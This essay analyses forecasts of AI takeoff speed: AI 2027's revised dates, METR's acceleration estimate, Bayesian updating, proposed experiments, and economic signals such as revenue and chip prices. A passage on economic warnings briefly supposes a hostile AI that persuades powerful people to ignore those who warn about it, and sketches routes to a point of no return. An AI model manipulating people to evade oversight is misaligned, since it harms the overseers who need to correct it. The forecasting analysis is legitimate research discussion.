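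*AI 2027* described an intelligence explosion in 2027, and many readers took that year as a firm prediction. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note saying that they didn't know when AGI would arrive. When they published the scenario, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later.

Both statements can be true. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 45% after that. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is in 2029, and there is an 80% chance that AGI won't arrive in 2027.

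The AI Futures Project has since moved its dates in both directions:

| Date of forecast | What the forecasters expected |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 is the most likely year for AGI, with somewhat later medians |
| Around the start of 2026 | AI can program autonomously in the early 2030s |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

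These milestones differ, so the table doesn't show exactly how far the group changed its mind. Newspapers sometimes confused them. The Irish Examiner ran the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, although Kokotajlo had mainly revised his forecast of when AI could program by itself.

METR reported an acceleration that surprised Lifland and colleagues less than three months after their previous forecast. Even the most aggressive version of their model in that forecast had put the probability of such an acceleration below 4%. The group had erred towards early dates in 2025 and had then apparently erred towards late ones.

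A forecaster who responds to strong evidence does better than one who never changes a forecast. But dates that move by several years and then back within about a year show how sensitive such forecasts are to a few observations. METR's estimate was itself uncertain, so a later correction could push the dates back again.

No single measure can capture how well *AI 2027* has matched events. METR's figures imply that actual progress is five months ahead of the scenario on one quantity, and a scenario can be roughly right about research speed but wrong about politics or the behaviour of AI systems. The group's return to 2027 makes its original date look more plausible but doesn't confirm it, because the scenario's central event, an intelligence explosion, hasn't happened yet.

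### Disasters that came late and AI that came early

The failures of dated warnings support scepticism about catastrophe, while the tournament supports expecting AI to improve faster than most people think. But both records have exceptions. Forecasts of AI progress have often been too slow since about 2021, but some earlier ones were too fast. In 1965, the economist Herbert Simon expected that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, and Yudkowsky's 2001 forecast of AI was also too early by many years. Among the warnings of catastrophe, Rees's may have come true.

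A forecast of catastrophe usually combines a claim that a technology will exist by some date with a claim that disaster will follow. Snow was right that China would soon have the bomb but wrong about the explosions he predicted. Rees expected biotechnology to put dangerous viruses within more people's reach. In 2018, he recounts, a Canadian team reported synthesising an extinct horsepox virus, which implied that someone could make smallpox too. Nobody has released such a virus. In both cases, dangerous abilities spread without immediately causing the expected disaster.

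A forecaster who learned from both records might therefore raise the probability that powerful AI arrives soon and lower the probability that catastrophe follows. For example, estimates of 30% and 50% give a total risk of 15%, and revising them to 50% and 25% gives 12.5%. Both corrections are large, but they nearly cancel out. The forecaster could accept that people who predicted catastrophe in the past were overconfident and still have good reason to estimate a substantial risk.

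The nuclear record should also reassure people less about AI than about nuclear weapons. A few governments could prevent nuclear war by choosing not to fire their weapons, but Christiano fears AI systems that act on their own. The nuclear taboo also took time to develop. When Johnson spoke in 1964, leaders had had 19 years to get used to the idea that these weapons were different. A gradual takeoff might give people time to develop similar restraint around dangerous AI, but in a takeoff that lasted months, they would have to rely on the rules and habits they already had.

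## Which observations would tell the two pictures apart?

People who expect a fast takeoff and people who expect a gradual one make similar predictions about the years before AI takes over AI research. Those who expect an intelligence explosion think it starts only at that point, so steady progress beforehand is only weak evidence against their view. Even after it starts, the fast and gradual paths stay close together for a while.

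Suppose the efficiency of AI software doubles in six months. On one path, every later doubling also takes six months. On the other, each takes 11% less time than the last, as in the simple model of automated research with returns of 1.2. The number of doublings would be:

| Time | Steady path | Accelerating path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | 2.1 |
| 2 years | 4 | 5.0 |
| 3 years | 6 | 9.2 |
| 4 years | 8 | 17.8 |

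After one year, software on the accelerating path is only about 10% more efficient than on the other path. METR estimated the acceleration at Anthropic at about twofold but wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3. An estimate that uncertain is too imprecise to detect a 10% difference. After four years the gap is roughly 900-fold, which would be obvious without careful measurement.

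A faster takeoff also leaves less time to use the evidence. Suppose people notice the acceleration once it is a full doubling ahead of the steady path, and then need a year to agree on a response. In this example, where the returns to research are 1.2, they notice after about 24 months and have another 31 before the curve becomes vertical. If the returns are 2, they notice after 14 months but have only about six left, which is less than the year they need.

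*Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, a January 2026 post on the discussion site LessWrong, grades possible observations as strong, medium or weak evidence. Its author expected some evidence within a year and "reasonably decisive evidence by 2030". The decisive evidence could come too late if the AI Futures Project's dates are right.

One commenter doubts that early evidence will be informative, because an explosion may depend on some mental ability that people can hardly increase but AI can, such as learning from very few experiments. Studying research before AI has that ability would then be like trying to predict how fast COVID-19 would spread using data from the years before the virus existed. The author replies that the first automated researchers will probably resemble a large human workforce, so an explosion is less likely to start if the returns to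 that kind of labour are too low. This is a good reason to collect early evidence, but a disappointing result for one generation of AI wouldn't rule out an explosion with the next.

### How far one observation can move a forecast

Evidence changes the odds between two views by a simple rule:

*new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if takeoff is fast ÷ its chance if takeoff is gradual)*

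Someone who starts at even odds and sees something twice as likely under a fast takeoff as under a gradual one should move to odds of 2 to 1, or 67%, that takeoff will be fast. Reaching 95% requires odds of 19 to 1, which takes five independent observations of this strength.

The olympiad bet is a real example of evidence that shifts the odds by a factor of about two. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano wrote that Yudkowsky would earn "1 bit" of credit if an AI won gold, and calculated that he himself would gain only about an eighth as much if none did. He also wrote that a gold medal might raise his own probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, which multiplies the odds by about 2.3. But he thought it would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had been working on mathematical proofs by AI.

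An observation can have a much larger factor only if one side considers it very unlikely. These probabilities are invented, but they show the pattern:

| Observation within the next two years | Chance if fast | Chance if gradual | Evidence if it happens | Evidence if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves more famous mathematical problems | 98% | 95% | almost none | 2.5 to 1 for gradual |
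| Progress stays at twice its old pace | 80% | 40% | 2 to 1 for fast | 3 to 1 for gradual |
| Software progress keeps accelerating with fixed computing power | 50% | 5% | 10 to 1 for fast | 1.9 to 1 for gradual |
| World output grows 10% in a year before AI can replace AI researchers | 5% | 40% | 8 to 1 for gradual | 1.6 to 1 for fast |

Impressive new results from AI are therefore often poor evidence about takeoff, since both sides expect them.

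### Acceleration with fixed computing power

Davidson's key question is whether AI's improvement of AI can keep accelerating while computing power stays fixed. In a software-only explosion, each doubling of software efficiency should take less time than the last, even if researchers get no more chips. In a gradual takeoff, doubling times should stop shrinking and eventually lengthen.

A chip shortage could provide this test without anyone planning it. According to the LessWrong post, continued acceleration after chip supplies approach their limits would be strong evidence for a fast takeoff. Companies and outside evaluators with access to their records could measure this acceleration directly.

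A fair test has to track the computing power used for experiments, because holding the total number of chips constant isn't enough. Suppose a company's supply stops growing, but it raises the share it uses for experiments from 20% to 40%. Its researchers now have twice as much computing power, and their progress might speed up for that reason alone. Tadepalli makes this objection to crediting AI with most of Anthropic's acceleration. The test also has to last long enough for a one-time gain, such as a better training method, to wear off.

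Outsiders can also look at researchers who have always been short of chips. If universities with a few processors, or Chinese companies under export controls, keep making large contributions to algorithms, experiments may need less computing power than sceptics think. The LessWrong author rates this as strong evidence too, and rates Anthropic's past success against competitors with more chips as medium evidence. But a leading company may have made the same advances earlier and kept them secret. A small laboratory's success is also weak evidence of what the next large improvement will require.

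### Varying labour and computing power separately

The effects of researchers and chips are hard to separate in company records, because successful companies acquire more of both at once. Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from the same records by changing how they measured computing power. An experiment could avoid this problem by assigning researchers and chips at random.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets. A fuller version would also vary labour. For example, sixty teams might try to reduce the computation needed to train a small language model to a fixed score, each with a randomly assigned number of AI agents and hours of chip time. Teams with many agents and little chip time would be the most informative.

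The increase in labour has to be very large. In the standard model with equal weights, extra labour speeds up research by these factors if computing power stays the same:

| Increase in labour | Elasticity of 0.5 (chips limit progress) | Elasticity of 1 (no ceiling) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.6 | 2 |
| 25 times | 1.9 | 5 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 10 |

Ordinary differences between teams could hide the gap between 1.6 and 2 in a trial with four times the labour, but the corresponding gap would be easy to see with a hundred times as much. Nobody could hire that many human researchers for a trial, though AI agents may make one that large affordable.

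A small trial could still mislead in either direction. An improvement that works on small models may fail on large ones, and few organisations have the computing power to check, since doing so takes as much as training a leading model. Ho and Whitfill therefore doubt that experiments will settle the question. One commenter would prefer to study the obstacles to automating real research tasks, such as AI's need for a lot of data and its difficulty learning continuously. Both kinds of study seem useful, since automation has to happen before the returns to automated labour matter.

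Ho and Whitfill also want to know how much software progress comes from better training data. They think a large share would make an explosion less likely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that data quality might account for most of the progress. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, reports a comparison of public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 in which data explained more of the improvement.

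Patel interprets this result differently. The data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate artificial examples, and he thinks automated researchers could do the same work. The share of progress that comes from data is therefore weak evidence by itself. A more useful test would be whether AI agents can improve a dataset without buying new material or hiring experts in other subjects.

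### Tasks without checkable answers

Patel expects AI that excels at AI research to compress the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into one year. He accepts that today's AI is narrow, and that a system able to solve a Millennium Prize problem still can't edit his videos. But he argues that learning algorithms are general. The transformer began as a way to translate text and later worked for images, and developers first refined reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming.

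Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research isn't enough to produce superintelligence in every field. If Patel is right, AI should get better at open-ended work soon after it gets better at AI research, whereas Reed's argument implies that the gap between the two should persist or widen. Anyone with access to the models could test this by asking experts to compare human and AI work, without telling them which is which, on tasks such as planning a research programme, negotiating a contract or managing a project that goes wrong.

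These tests are easy to corrupt. Graders may reward fluent writing, and developers may train models on whatever the test rewards. Cindy Wu, a critic whom Patel answers, argues that turning a vague goal into a measure that AI can't exploit is most of the work of building AGI. Patel suggests measures that don't depend on any particular training method, such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. New games would be hard to prepare for. The hours of practice an AI needs would separate the two sides better than whether it wins, because Ege Erdil, who doubts that an explosion is near, also expects AI to beat any game on Steam by the end of 2027.

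A better test would track the delay between progress in AI research and progress in open-ended planning. Suppose AI reaches the level of a good professional at AI research 18 months before it does at open-ended planning. If the delay at expert level is three months, skills are carrying over faster. If it is four years, a company could have superhuman AI researchers and still lack AI that can outmanoeuvre a government.

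### The gap between internal and public models

A company in the middle of an intelligence explosion might use its best models for research rather than sell them. Ho and Whitfill warn that AI progress could then accelerate before most of the world knows about it. In a gradual takeoff, competition should push companies to release useful models quickly, so the gap between internal and public models should stay fairly small.

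Evaluators could measure the gap between a company's internal and public models by giving both the same tests. They would need to report the gap in months as well as points, because faster progress widens the gap in points even if the company holds models back for the same length of time. At Anthropic's earlier pace of 15 points a year on its capability index, an internal model six months ahead of the public one would score 7.5 points higher. At 29 points a year, it would score 14.5 points higher.

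A delay may also be longer because a company spends more time on safety tests or lacks the chips to serve an expensive model to millions of customers. The delay is most informative alongside a record of what the model does inside the company. It is much stronger evidence of an explosion if the model runs thousands of experiments during that time than if the model is only being held for a safety review.

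### Large gains from single ideas

On Yudkowsky's view, a single missing idea could make AI far more capable almost at once, while Christiano expected many improvements, each fairly small. Researchers can compare these views by training models with and without a new idea, using the same data and computation, and measuring how much the idea improves the model.

Researchers would have to measure efficiency gains at several scales of training. Epoch AI suggests that a few ideas whose benefits grow with scale may account for much of the measured efficiency progress. If one idea makes training twice as efficient at first, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in computation, training is 16 times as efficient after three such increases. A chart would show four steady doublings, although researchers made only one discovery.

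So a smooth curve doesn't prove that progress came from many small ideas or that a sudden jump is coming. These particular gains would stop if computing power stopped growing. A jump in test scores can also mislead. In spring 2026, Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos seemed to represent six months of progress in two months, but cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor. He thought an unusually large training run was one of the most likely explanations.

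The LessWrong author would also watch the time between major breakthroughs. If another discovery as important as the transformer arrives in 2027, ideas may not be getting much harder to find. This is fairly weak evidence, partly because people often recognise a breakthrough only years later.

### World output as a warning

Kokotajlo argues that economic growth is a poor guide to when AI will become dangerous and how fast takeoff will be. Faster growth and the point of no return would both result from AI, but they may require different AI abilities and take different amounts of time to follow once AI has those abilities, so expecting them to arrive together requires a reason.

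He gives several ways the point of no return could come first. An AI that costs $1 million a day to run would be too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but it could still advise a political faction. Factories take years to build, and conquest can be faster. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in about two years. Rival powers might keep their best AI for themselves. AI could also improve so quickly that, by the time one generation has raised economic growth, a later and more dangerous generation already exists. A hostile AI might not need to conquer anyone at first if it could persuade powerful people to keep ignoring the few who warn about it.

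Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. Europeans ruled most of the Americas by 1700, before the industrial revolution and long before world growth rose sharply. A critic replied that Europe itself was already growing unusually fast. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500 and 0.39% a year from 1500 to 1700, while the world's population had grown by about 0.08% a year in the two thousand years before 1000. Kokotajlo conceded that this weakened his example. People who want an economic warning should therefore watch the leading countries and industries as well as the world total.

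When AI's output grows at a steady rate, a faster rate makes the acceleration in world output look more sudden. Suppose human output stays constant and AI's output is added to it. If AI's output triples every year, world output first doubles within a year when AI goes from producing as much as people to producing three times as much. Over the preceding four years, AI's output rose from about 1% of people's to 100%, so world output almost doubled. Growth of about threefold a year is therefore the boundary in Christiano's output-doubling test. If AI's output grows 2.5-fold a year, world output nearly triples in the four years before its first one-year doubling. If it grows tenfold a year, world output rises by only about 12% in the corresponding four years.

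This calculation understates the case for the gradual view because it ignores how AI makes people more productive. If workers using AI produce more than workers and AI would separately, growth appears earlier. The rate also has to last until AI produces about as much as all people combined, which current trends don't guarantee.

In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano suggested economic terms on which he would lose a bet before any catastrophe. For example, he would concede if output grew by 50% in a year after growing by less than 10% the year before. Such a jump would be very strong evidence for a fast takeoff, but on Yudkowsky's view it might never happen, because the AI could act first.

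### The diffusion gap

In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defines the "diffusion gap" as the time between when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and when it actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap will be shorter than three years and a 50% chance that it will be shorter than ten.

Personal computers took about 20 years to reach most of the jobs where they were valuable, and AI has so far spread faster. Alexander thinks regulation is the strongest reason to expect a long gap. But AI could shorten the gap by doing the adoption work itself, such as connecting to a company's systems and training the staff.

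His median estimate is four years between AI that can do those jobs and AI that is smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. Superhuman AI would therefore probably exist before ordinary workplaces had finished adopting earlier systems. In his most likely scenario, AGI arrives in 2031, output rises almost vertically in the late 2030s and early 2040s, and the point of no return comes at around the same time as that rise. Even in this fairly slow scenario, someone who waited for the steep rise in output before acting would have little or no time left.

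Slow adoption is therefore only weak evidence that AI's abilities are improving slowly, but it does count against the claim that weaker AI will transform the world before the most powerful AI exists.

### Revenue and the price of chips

AI companies' revenue responds sooner than world output, and usefulness to paying customers is hard to fake. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues began using revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers to forecast automation, because nobody knows what time horizon an AI needs to replace programmers. Todd reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026.

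Total growth in those figures could speed up even if no company's growth did, because the faster-growing companies make up more of the total each year. If one company has revenue of 100 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another has revenue of 10 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. Todd thought this explained much of the apparent acceleration, with OpenAI growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. He also doubted that Anthropic could keep up its growth in the first quarter of 2026, equivalent to 81-fold a year, without far more chips.

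By November, Patel was asking Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if progress had doubled. A shortage of chips could explain both. Suppose a company doubles its supply of chips and charges 30% more for each hour of use, but cuts the share that serves customers from 60% to 40%. Revenue grows by a factor of

2 × (40 ÷ 60) × 1.3 = 1.7

while the computing power left for research and training triples. If revenue had tripled the year before, investors would see a sharp slowdown just as research sped up. Revenue would also lag if the best models were unreleased, if customers were slow to adopt them, or if competition from free models kept prices down.

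The rental price of chips can help distinguish these explanations. It should fall if revenue slows because customers want less AI, and rise if revenue slows because chips are scarce. Todd notes that the price of computing power had historically fallen by about 30% a year but rose by 30% in four months in early 2026. A leading chip then cost about $2 an hour to rent and could run about ten AI workers at GPT-5's level. He thinks the rental price could eventually approach a white-collar wage of $50 an hour if AI workers became as good as people.

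High chip prices would show that AI was valuable, but not what kind of takeoff to expect, because companies would compete for chips in a gradual takeoff too. Slower revenue growth is therefore not evidence against an explosion if chip prices are rising. If prices were falling and chips sat idle, slower growth would be fairly good evidence against an explosion.

### What could embarrass each side by the end of 2027

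The easiest forecast to check comes from Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Suppose one forecaster gives this a 70% chance and a sceptic gives it 10%. If 2027 ends without such a system, the evidence favours the sceptic by 0.9/0.3, or 3 to 1. If one arrives, the evidence favours the first forecaster by 7 to 1.

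Outsiders may not agree on whether it has arrived, since no company has to test this by firing its researchers. Companies could instead ask their staff, as OpenAI did, how many colleagues they would give up to keep the latest AI. If, in December 2027, researchers at every leading company would still much rather lose their AI tools than their colleagues, the forecast will look badly wrong.

Evidence that automating AI research does little to speed up progress would count more against an intelligence explosion than a missed date would. Suppose AI does most of the research at Anthropic by late 2027, but progress has fallen back to its pace before October 2025. That would suggest that automated labour adds little without more chips or new data, and moving the forecast to 2029 wouldn't answer the objection. But if progress is three times its old pace and researchers still do a few essential tasks,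 the forecasters may only have been early.

The absence of superintelligence by November 2027 would be weaker evidence, because Christiano gave superintelligence only a one in three chance of arriving by then, even without a slowdown. Forecasters should say now what would count as a deliberate slowdown, so that they can't later excuse a missed date by pointing to a few delayed releases.

Gradualists would have trouble explaining a superhuman AI researcher that arrives while world output is still growing by 3% a year, especially if AI then surpasses experts in other fields within months. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan would have to revise their view of open-ended work if expert reviewers began to accept AI's research papers as readily as people's, though they could still be right that hospitals and courts change slowly. Kokotajlo gives a probability of over 50% to an intelligence explosion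 before 2029 that produces AI better than any expert, and Erdil gives about 20%, so such an explosion would favour Kokotajlo's view over Erdil's by at least 2.5 to 1.

### Evidence that only companies have

AI companies hold most of the evidence needed for these tests, including internal scores, how much computing power they use for experiments and how much of their research AI does. Todd's list of things to watch in spring 2026 included whether the next one or two major models would also be above the earlier trend. METR could check this sooner than outsiders because it saw scores from unreleased models.

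Outside access can also correct a company's choice of words. After METR read the private version of Anthropic's August estimate, Brinsa reports, it thought that "roughly two" would have told the public more than "less than two". (Anthropic did consider its private central estimate more likely to be too high than too low.)

METR's report had a large effect on forecasts even with most of its best evidence removed. *Crunch time is now more than ever* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Cotra's judgment that the report was the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. So much depended on one visit to one company, Anthropic, which is a weakness in the public evidence. Similar visits to OpenAI and Google DeepMind would show whether Anthropic is unusual.

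The LessWrong author notes that current transparency laws largely don't require companies to publish this kind of evidence, and wants future laws to require it. Anthropic's objection that details could help competitors is reasonable for training methods, but less so for a few summary figures. A company could report how much its computing power for experiments had grown since the previous quarter, and how much faster its internal scores were rising, without revealing its training methods. Independent evaluators could check the figures against private records.

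The reports would have to be frequent. METR's work at Anthropic took eleven weeks. Kinniment and colleagues found that the time horizons of public models, meaning the length of the tasks they can complete, were doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, time horizons would grow tenfold between annual reports.
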